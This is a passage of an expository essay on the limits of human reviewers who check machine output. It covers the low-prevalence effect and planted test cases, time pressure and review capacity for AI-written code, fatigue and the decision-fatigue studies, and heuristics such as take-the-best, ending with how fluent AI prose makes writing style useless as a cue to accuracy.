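Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in people who supply reference answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, they reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. In one condition, 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this percentage but received no feedback after the practice rounds. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. The miss rate rose when Epping and colleagues took the majority answer from seven randomly drawn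 judgments of each picture.

The arithmetic is easiest with three voters. Let p now stand for the chance that one person correctly recognises a cancerous cell, and assume that the three judge independently and equally well. The chance that all three are right is p³, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3p²(1 − p). Together these give the chance that the majority is right:

3p² − 2p³

If three people each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right only 35% of the time. Whenever each person's chance is below 50%, the vote does worse than a single person, and adding more voters makes it worse still. With a miss rate of 51.1%, each person recognises a cancerous cell 48.9% of the time, and a three-person vote lowers that by about half a percentage point. Real judgments don't follow this formula exactly, because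 some cells are harder to recognise than others. In all the conditions with 25, 50 or 75% cancerous cells, voting reduced both misses and false alarms.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such platforms can produce good labels. The 290 participants got feedback on a third of the pictures, for which the platform already had the answers. In the other pictures, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells in the pictures with feedback (20% or 50%) and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability.

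When 20% of the cells in the feedback pictures were cancerous, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other pictures and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, as would happen if people needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous. Asking for probabilities helped once the researchers combined people's answers, because an answer of "40%" carries more information than a "no". With the 20% feedback, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the average of nine probabilities missed clearly fewer.

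Correcting people's probability estimates afterwards produced the lowest miss rate in the 20% condition. The researchers used the pictures with known answers to estimate how far people understated the chance of cancer, then adjusted their other answers accordingly. When they corrected only each person's own answers, individual misses rose to nearly 60%. When they also corrected the group's averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. They tested the method on only one task, and it needs a set of cases with known answers, which many organisations don't have. Without such a correction, a machine trained on people's answers may pick up some of their bias. An image classifier trained on yes-or-no labels that missed 28% of the cancerous cells missed 24% itself.

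### Inserted test cases

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airports in many countries already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports mainly use the system to train and monitor staff. Some research found that detection rates rose in airports that adopted it, but the performance data are classified.

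Planting targets has worked better than most alternatives. Researchers have tried filming people while they search, showing them which parts of the picture they have not yet looked at, and making them wait before they answer. None of these removed the low-prevalence effect. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that presenting the display in two halves did not help either.

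In a 2007 baggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with targets, interrupted the search, and people received feedback only during these bursts. Misses in the low-prevalence bags fell to the level usual at 50% prevalence, but false alarms rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. In two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who read cervical smears, bursts also improved sensitivity.

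Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases would use readers' time better than double reading. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Having only one person read each image at first would free half of the reading time. Chen and Howe filled that time with images that always contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. They told the participants, most of them students with no medical training, about the added images and their purpose.

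In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T against a noisy background. Planted targets probably increased both hits and false alarms, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs to represent malignant tumours and sharp-edged discs to represent benign ones. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was roughly the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but the study is weak support for that advice because each experiment had only 13 or 14 first readers, none of them a radiologist. It does show that planted cases may increase false alarms when real targets and harmless findings look alike.

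Becker and colleagues had better results with simpler material. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T and feedback helped students find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms. The planted targets worked as well scattered through the session as in a single burst.

In the next experiment, people looked for two targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. The larger a letter's share of the planted targets, the more its detection improved. When every planted target was a T, for example, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os.

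Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 people, suggested why. Hits rose from 68% to 76% when the session included planted targets. Misses in which people never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays that contained one. People looked first at shapes that resembled the most frequently planted target. They did not get better at recognising a target once they had looked at it, and they did not inspect more items before giving up. In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, though people who received feedback did better overall.

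Becker and colleagues infer from the lack of extra false alarms that sensitivity improved. But false alarms stayed at around 2% or less, so a lower criterion might have gone unnoticed, much as floor effects confuse studies of the vigilance decrement. The eye movements are stronger evidence of improved sensitivity. They also help to explain why Chen and Howe's second experiment turned out differently, because a T is easier to recognise than a blurred disc once a person looks at it. Planted cases probably help most when reviewers are looking in the wrong place. When reviewers look at an error and can't tell that it is one, planted cases are more likely to replace some misses with false alarms.

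The hard part of testing people who check a machine's output is deciding which errors to plant. If an organisation plants arithmetic slips in reports drafted by a language model, its reviewers may catch more of those slips and score higher on the tests, but miss invented citations as often as before.

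## Do workload and fatigue make judgments worse?

A reviewer who makes more mistakes late in the day may have had too little time for each case, slept too little, or made too many decisions that day. People tend to call all of these fatigue, but the remedies differ. Extra staff would give each case more time but would do little for somebody who has been awake for 20 hours. Hurry and sleep loss clearly harm performance, but a large and careful recent test found little support for decision fatigue, the claimed decline in decision quality after many decisions.

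### Speed against accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy by assuming that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. Imagine a reviewer who has to decide whether a machine has summarised an insurance claim correctly. Each detail she checks points towards one verdict or the other. Suppose a detail points to the correct verdict with probability p = 0.6 and to the wrong one with probability q = 0.4, and she decides as soon as one verdict is n details ahead. Her chance of being right is:

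P = 1 / [1 + (q/p)ⁿ]

The average number of details she has to check is:

n(2P − 1) / (p − q)

If each detail takes her just under two seconds, the formulas give these results:

| Lead she requires (n) | Details checked, on average | Average time | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 seconds | 77% |
| 5 | 19 | 37 seconds | 88% |
| 8 | 37 | 72 seconds | 96% |
| 12 | 59 | 115 seconds | 99% |

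Suppose she has 300 claims to check in six hours. Without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each, enough for a lead of eight, and gets about 11 of them wrong. If the volume doubles, she has 36 seconds per claim, must settle for a lead of about five, and gets about 70 of the 600 wrong. That is about six times as many mistakes for twice the work, even though she is as skilled and alert as before.

The exact figures depend on how informative the details are, and in a real document one detail may settle the matter while the next ten are worthless. The more important result is that each extra second adds less accuracy than the one before. Cutting the average time from 115 seconds to 72 lowers the reviewer's accuracy by three percentage points, while cutting it from 37 to 16 saves only half as much time and lowers her accuracy by 11 points. An organisation could therefore cut review times several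 times with little loss of accuracy, then lose far more with another cut that looks no bigger.

In this example the reviewer needs as much evidence to pass a claim as to flag it. In many jobs passing takes less evidence, because reviewers must justify an objection but usually not an approval. A reviewer who runs out of time before finding anything wrong therefore approves the output, so time pressure adds more misses than false alarms.

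### Radiologists and patent examiners

In a 2015 pilot study, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each read 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Together they made 6 major misses in the 60 scans they read at normal speed and 16 in the 60 they read at double speed. Four of the five radiologists did worse when they hurried.

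With so few scans, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Sokolovskaya said in an interview (*Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, 2015) that a larger study at several hospitals would help confirm the result. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin made a similar complaint about the wider literature, much of which rests on a few radiologists reading a few scans.

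Reading time seems to matter less when radiologists choose their own pace. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers 4,862 bowel scans, which radiologists searched for small growths called polyps. Those who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps, but a 16% longer reading time went with only a 1% higher detection rate. These radiologists spent an average of half an hour on a normal scan, so most of them may already have reached the point where more time adds little. Slow and fast readers may also differ in skill. A busy shift is closer to being told to hurry, and AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists made more mistakes on shifts with more brain and spine scans to read. They more often failed to see something than misjudged what they saw, as one would expect if they stopped searching too soon.

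An examiner at the United States Patent Office spends an average of 19 hours on an application, reading it, searching earlier patents and publications for anything similar, and writing up a decision. The office sets target hours based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

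When patent examiners had less time for each application, they searched less and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. These objections take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The time per application fell by about half between the lowest and highest examiner grades in the comparison, and the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

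Promoted examiners are also more experienced and better paid, and either might make them more willing to grant patents. Frakes and Wasserman could separate these influences from the effect of having less time because some promotions raise pay without reducing the time allowed per application, and because examiners reach the same grade after different lengths of service. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners do not tend to get better inventions.

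When promotions cut examiners' time, the extra patents the examiners granted were probably weaker ones. A higher grant rate alone could mean that they had been too strict before, but a smaller share of the inventions they approved after promotion also won patents in Europe and Japan, where the rules are much the same and the patent offices spend more on each application. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can explain why it doesn't, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. Under the opposite presumption, hurried examiners might have turned down good inventions.

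### Review capacity when machines write the code

When a machine produces more work, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the product. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

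The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median length of a pull request had also risen, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment, which leaves no record of what the reviewer thought, stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these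 figures measure visible effort, not sensitivity (d′). Still, the number of changes worth commenting on is very unlikely to have stayed the same while the total number of changes tripled.

Despite this, the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) did not rise. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

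The merge rate is weak evidence even for that, because more lenient reviewing also keeps it high. The revert rate is better evidence because reverts happen after review, but developers revert a change only after noticing something wrong with it. The rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and working code that no one on the team understands. The company's label may also favour safer changes. The evidence suggests that thinner review did no quick and obvious damage at a company whose AI tools were also checking the code. It may have done slower damage, or equally none, if many of the earlier comments were about matters of taste.

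The reviewers did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Review became less thorough because the volume of work had grown so much.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks public AI research and development projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers on these projects wrote fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the changes showed detectable AI use. The decline could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, or that changes have become longer and more repetitive.

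Having more to check may also tire people. In 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 workers who use AI and described what they called "AI brain fry", a mental fog after long stretches of supervising AI tools. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, reports that workers who did a lot of oversight had 12% more mental fatigue, while those who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. These figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of how well they perform when tired. A survey also can't separate the effect of oversight from the effect of the demanding jobs that often involve it. The findings are reasonable evidence that the work feels exhausting, but weak evidence about how many errors people miss.

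One response is to send people fewer cases when they are busiest. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for submarine crews who watch for cyberattacks. They have not yet tested whether their estimate of a crew's workload predicts missed alerts.

### Lost sleep and long shifts

Sleep loss affects some abilities much more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 147 cognitive tests from 70 articles. Lapses of attention in simple tasks, where a person fails to respond to an obvious signal, increased by 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. A sleepy person can apparently still think through a problem that holds her interest, at least for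 the length of a laboratory test, but she is much less fit to watch a system in which little happens.

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with a shorter one that had no such shifts. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one.

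A larger trial in six children's intensive care units, which Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, had the opposite result. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on schedules without 24-hour shifts and 79 on schedules with them. The hospitals had shortened the shifts without hiring enough doctors to fill the gaps, so each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. After adjusting for the number of patients per doctor, the researchers no longer found more errors with the shorter shifts. That adjustment can't show what would have happened with full staffing. But a manager who sends tired reviewers home early and leaves their queue to the others may well face the same problem.

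### The parole boards

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper suggested that judges worn down by a run of decisions fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

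That explanation holds only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and boards granted their requests less often anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

Another objection is that granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge with ten minutes left before lunch may put off a promising case and hear a hopeless one instead. The last cases before lunch would then mostly be refusals even if the judge were not tired. Andreas Glöckner used simulations in 2016 to show that this kind of planning could produce part of the drop.

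The size of the effect also made people suspicious. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist, argued that if a few hours without food could wipe out a two-in-three chance of parole, the effects of hunger would be obvious in every workplace each day before lunch. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most critics of the parole study thought it overestimated the effect, and that a still-unpublished follow-up study found a weaker one. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes a study of 39,157 court cases in which the hour of the hearing had small and inconsistent effects on whether judges released defendants before trial.

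The theory behind decision fatigue, known as ego depletion, is also in doubt. It holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, people do something that takes willpower, such as resisting a habit, and then perform worse on an unrelated task. Choudhury and Saravanan note that several preregistered attempts, in which the researchers committed to a method in advance, failed to reproduce this result. The two largest, published in 2016 and 2021, each involved more than 20 laboratories and found effects close to zero.

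Decision fatigue could exist even if that theory is wrong. People might remain able to think hard but become less willing to, as in the opportunity-cost account of vigilance. Andersson and colleagues took this view. If thinking feels less worth the effort after hours of work, people should gather less information about each case and rely more on what they already expect.

### The Swedish nurses

Andersson and colleagues tested this on nurses at a Swedish telephone service, who talk to callers about their symptoms and rate on a five-step scale how urgently they need to see somebody. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and planned analysis before the researchers had access to the data. This matters in this field because researchers can attribute almost any change over a day to fatigue. They have explained both more prescriptions and fewer operations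 as the easy option, and it is seldom hard to argue after the fact that whatever became more common was easier.

The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their default, the rating each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, since sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions.

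The researchers compared tired nurses with fresh ones in the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours, on average, and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in near-random order, so their callers should have been equally ill. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, using only breaks where the nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession both before and after.

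Neither prediction came true. In all four tests, the Bayes factor, which shows how many times as likely the data are under one hypothesis as under another, was above 22 in favour of no effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a Bayes factor depends heavily on which effects the rival hypothesis allows for, and here it allowed for enormous ones. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of 10 points for the effect on urgency, on a scale from 0 to 4. A hypothesis that assigns most of its probability to huge effects fits the data poorly whenever the real effect is small. If the rival hypothesis instead assumes effects of about the size the study set out to detect, a rough calculation from the published estimates puts the Bayes factor for urgency in the overlapping shifts close to 1, which favours neither side.

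Tired nurses rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent in the overlapping shifts and 0.04 less urgent before a break. Their odds of choosing the default were 7% higher in one comparison and 9% lower in the other. One of the researchers, Persson, had earlier reported that the share of patients orthopaedic surgeons booked for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day. The team designed the nurse study to detect an effect half that size. All four results rule out an effect that large, but a very small one remains possible.

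The study measured whether nurses' ratings shifted up or down on average, not how accurate they were. If tired nurses had rated some calls too high and about as many too low, the average would hardly have moved. The nurses also had regular breaks and took about 21 calls in a typical shift, so the result provides little evidence about a reviewer with 300 cases or someone who approves the same kind of prompt all day.

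### Prescriptions by time of day

In the Swedish data, nurses also gave the highest urgency rating to more calls later in the day: 14.8% at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise, which could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue, probably came from a change in the callers rather than in the nurses. When local clinics close, for instance, people with urgent problems have fewer other places to turn.

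Most studies that report decision fatigue in medicine rely on patterns like those in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 262,456 consultations with 2,909 family doctors in Australia. Maier, Powell and colleagues predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients tend to ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that need explaining. For every 15 more patients a doctor saw, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. These three results fit the prediction and appeared again in data from an earlier period. Opioid prescriptions did not change significantly, and prescriptions of benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, fell, contrary to the prediction.

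Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for their visit. People with a long-standing condition may book a morning check-up, while someone with a sore throat takes whatever slot is left. That alone could produce more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer statin prescriptions in the afternoon.

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes some of this problem. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of its data on about two million visits to Israeli army clinics. The share of soldiers with a nose or throat infection who received antibiotics showed no consistent trend over the day, and neither did the share of soldiers with back pain whom doctors sent for an X-ray. The share of visits in which doctors granted sick leave did fall, from 12.4% at eight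 in the morning to 8% at four in the afternoon, but that comparison included every kind of complaint. Gutman and colleagues attribute the decline to decision fatigue, but it is at least as likely that soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing in the morning.

Doctors' decisions change over the day, but the change shrinks or disappears when the patients compared are most alike. An organisation that reviews machine output can run a better-controlled test than any of these studies, because a computer supplies its reviewers' cases. The computer can shuffle the queue and plant equally difficult errors early in one reviewer's day and late in another's.

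## When do rules of thumb help, and when do they mislead?

A reviewer with 36 seconds for each insurance claim has to decide from part of the evidence, even when she is well rested. She may check only the payout figure, or approve a summary because it reads like the last twenty good ones. Psychologists call a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information a heuristic.

Herbert Simon argued from the 1940s onwards that everybody is in her position. Even in chess, where every position has a best move, neither a person nor a computer can work it out in a reasonable time. People therefore "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough. How well such a shortcut works also depends on the task. Simon compared human reasoning to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is what the mind can compute and the other is the structure of the task. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complain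 in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that most later researchers studied only the mind.

### Representativeness, availability and anchoring

The best-known research on how shortcuts go wrong is the "heuristics and biases" programme that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. Their 1974 paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describes heuristics as generally quite useful but sometimes a cause of severe and systematic errors. It compares using them to judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works but makes objects seem too far away when visibility is poor.

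People who rely on *representativeness* judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the chance that each was an engineer. Some participants heard that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Without a description, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. One description mentioned only that a man was married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which fits either profession. The correct answers were therefore still 70% and 30%, but participants in both groups ignored the proportions and answered 50%. A reviewer makes the same mistake if she judges a citation by how genuine it looks and forgets how often the system produces fake ones.

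*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees of two members could be formed from a group of ten, and how many committees of eight. The median estimates were 70 and 20. The right answer is 45 for both, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. People gave a higher estimate for the smaller committees because those are easier to imagine. A reviewer may likewise overestimate how common an error is if it embarrassed her last week, and underestimate how common one is if she has never seen it.

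*Anchoring* occurs when people start from some number and adjust it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If an obviously random number can shift an estimate by 20 points, a machine's suggested answer might too.

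The experiments show that people make these errors and that trying harder does not always prevent them. But they are a poor guide to how often the errors happen in ordinary work, because the researchers designed puzzles in which the easy clue leads to the wrong answer.

### How take-the-best works

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, thinks that the heuristics-and-biases programme gave shortcuts an undeservedly bad name. He and Goldstein wrote one out in full, so that they could test how often it gives the right answer. Their rule, take-the-best, is for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person using it works from memory:

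1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue for each city.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether it does, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between two options. For example, in pairs where only one German city had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger 87% of the time. A valid cue is not always useful. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but it distinguished between the cities in only 2% of pairs.

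Suppose someone recognises both of these cities and knows the following facts:

| Cue (validity) | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| National capital (100%) | no | no |
| Former exposition site (91%) | no | no |
| Top-league football team (87%) | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line (78%) | no | yes |
| State capital (77%) | no | yes |

The first two cues do not separate the cities. The third favours A, so she chooses A without considering the last two. If she had counted the cues favouring each city, she would have chosen B by two to one. In take-the-best, several weaker cues cannot override a stronger one, which looks like an obvious flaw.

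Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, simulating people with different amounts of knowledge about the cities. They mainly compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the known cases. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average and regression 65.7%, although take-the-best used only about 6 of the 20 possible facts about each pair. The comparison did not test prediction, however, because the regression weights were fitted to the same cities used in the questions.

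A later comparison did use new cases. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report results from 20 sets of data, whose subjects ranged from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish:

| Rule | Cues used, on average | Correct on the cases it was fitted to | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weight for every cue | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
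| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression described the known cases best but did worse than take-the-best on new ones. The minimalist rule, which also stops at the first cue that separates the options but takes the cues in any order, came last. Using a single cue therefore worked well only when the good cues came first, and a reviewer who is new to a machine may not know which cues those are.

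Doctors can use a similar shortcut to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a method that asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm. If the patient's blood pressure is very low, the doctor doesn't need to ask the other two. This method classified patients more accurately than some statistical methods that used up to 19 measurements.

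### Why ignoring information can help

People tend to assume that a shortcut saves effort at the cost of accuracy. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, argue that this can be misleading. When a person or a program learns a rule from a limited number of cases, the rule can go wrong because it is too simple to fit the facts, which makes it wrong on average (bias). It can also go wrong because it fits accidents of those particular cases, so that a different sample would have produced a different rule (variance). Leaving aside what nobody could predict, the average squared error is:

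error = bias² + variance

For example, a manager knows from thousands of checks that a machine makes mistakes in 10% of its documents. She wants to know the rate for contracts, which is really 20%. If she assumes that contracts are like everything else, her estimate will always be 10 points too low, which gives a squared error of 0.10², or 0.01. She could instead check n contracts and use the rate she finds. That estimate has no bias, but its variance is 0.20 × 0.80 / n.

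With five contracts the variance is 0.032, so her estimate is typically off by about 18 points. About a third of the time she would find no mistakes and conclude that the machine never makes them. She would do better to use the crude 10%. The two methods are equally good at 16 contracts, and with 100 her own estimate is typically off by only 4 points.

Regression has the same difficulty as the manager with five contracts, because it must estimate a separate weight for every cue. Collins points out in *Model complexity* that giving every cue the same weight is biased but changes less from sample to sample. Take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues and which way each one points.

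The rule also does well when the importance of the cues falls off steeply. Suppose the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so even together they can't outweigh the first. Stopping at the first cue that separates the options always leads to the same choice as adding up all the weights, and is faster.

Both explanations imply that simple rules have limits. Their advantage should shrink as checked cases accumulate, and an organisation with thousands of such cases can probably do better by combining many cues statistically. If several cues are about equally strong, stopping at one ignores useful evidence.

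### The dispute over what counts as rational

In 1996 Gigerenzer debated the matter in print with Kahneman and Tversky, the founders of the heuristics-and-biases programme. His reply to them was titled "On narrow norms and vague heuristics", according to the list of publications on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Gerd Gigerenzer* page. The complaint that the heuristics are vague is largely about evidence, while the complaint that the norms are narrow is about what rationality requires.

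The first complaint, as Todd and Gigerenzer explain it, is that a label such as "availability" is hard to prove wrong. Unlike take-the-best, it does not specify what people recall, when they stop or how they decide. This is a good objection to availability as an explanation, but it does not change the experimental results, such as the estimates of 25 and 45 that people gave after watching a wheel.

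Gigerenzer's own evidence on whether people use these rules is mixed. When people recognised only one of two cities, they chose it about 90% of the time, and 92% of the time even after learning facts suggesting it was small. Todd and Gigerenzer take this as a sign that people use recognition, but a critic could call it a failure to use relevant evidence. In experiments where people had to look up cues one at a time, some searched as take-the-best predicts, especially under time pressure, but many seemed to use more complicated strategies.

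The two sides also disagreed about how much the errors depend on a problem's wording. Gigerenzer argued that people reason better about probabilities when they see them as counts, such as "7 out of 100", and experiments can test this claim.

Experiments can't settle what standard to hold people to. Tversky and Kahneman counted an answer as an error if it broke the laws of probability. In *Bounded Rationality* (1997), Gigerenzer objects that this reduces good reasoning to applying a formula without looking at the content and context of the problem. For instance, somebody who doubts that the researchers picked Dick at random has less reason to use the 70%. He and Todd prefer to evaluate a judgment by how accurate and fast it is in the real world and how little information it needs, and they don't mind if a person's judgments are inconsistent with one another.

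In defence of Tversky and Kahneman, their participants did use the 70% share of engineers when they had no description, so they seem to have thought it relevant. Ignoring it also makes guesses less accurate. Someone who guesses "engineer" for every uninformative description from that group will be right 70% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues defend the classical standards in *Fast, frugal, and rational* against the claim that take-the-best overturns them. The account of bias and variance partly supports them, since it is itself part of probability theory, and a good statistician with little data would also choose a simple rule.

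Both sides accept that people use shortcuts, which sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so they disagree less than it seems. Gigerenzer's standard is the natural one for somebody who checks a machine, since the job is to catch errors. By that standard, a shortcut is good if its cue tracks the truth in the setting where the reviewer uses it.

### Polished prose

A cue can be very useful in one setting and worthless in another that looks just like it. Imagine a reviewer who has spent years checking reports by human authors, 80% of which are correct. Careful authors tend to write well and get their facts right, so 90% of the correct reports are well written, but only 30% of the wrong ones are. Her employer then switches to a machine whose reports are also correct 80% of the time, but 98% of them are well written, whether or not they are correct. These figures are invented, but the problem is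 realistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users mistook a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy.

Bayes' rule shows how far a cue should change someone's mind:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (how often correct reports have the cue ÷ how often wrong reports have it)

Before the reviewer looks at a report, the odds that it is correct are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. For a well-written human report, she multiplies by 0.90/0.30, or 3, and gets odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. For a well-written machine report, she should multiply by 0.98/0.98, or 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%.

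Now suppose that she saves time by checking only the badly written reports. Out of every 1,000, she gets these results:

| | Human authors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written reports, which she checks | 220 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 140 | 4 |
| Well-written reports, which she passes | 780 | 980 |
| Errors among them | 60 | 196 |
| Share of all 200 wrong reports that she checks | 70% | 2% |

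When people wrote the reports, the shortcut of sorting them by style let her find most of the errors with about a fifth of the work. It is no better than picking 20 reports at random when the machine writes them. Her sensitivity (d′) when she sorts by style falls from about 1.8 to 0, although she is as skilled and careful as before. She is also unlikely to notice the problem. She has fewer reports to check than before, and if she still believes that 92% of well-written reports are correct, she will expect about 75 errors among the 980 she passes, when there are 196.

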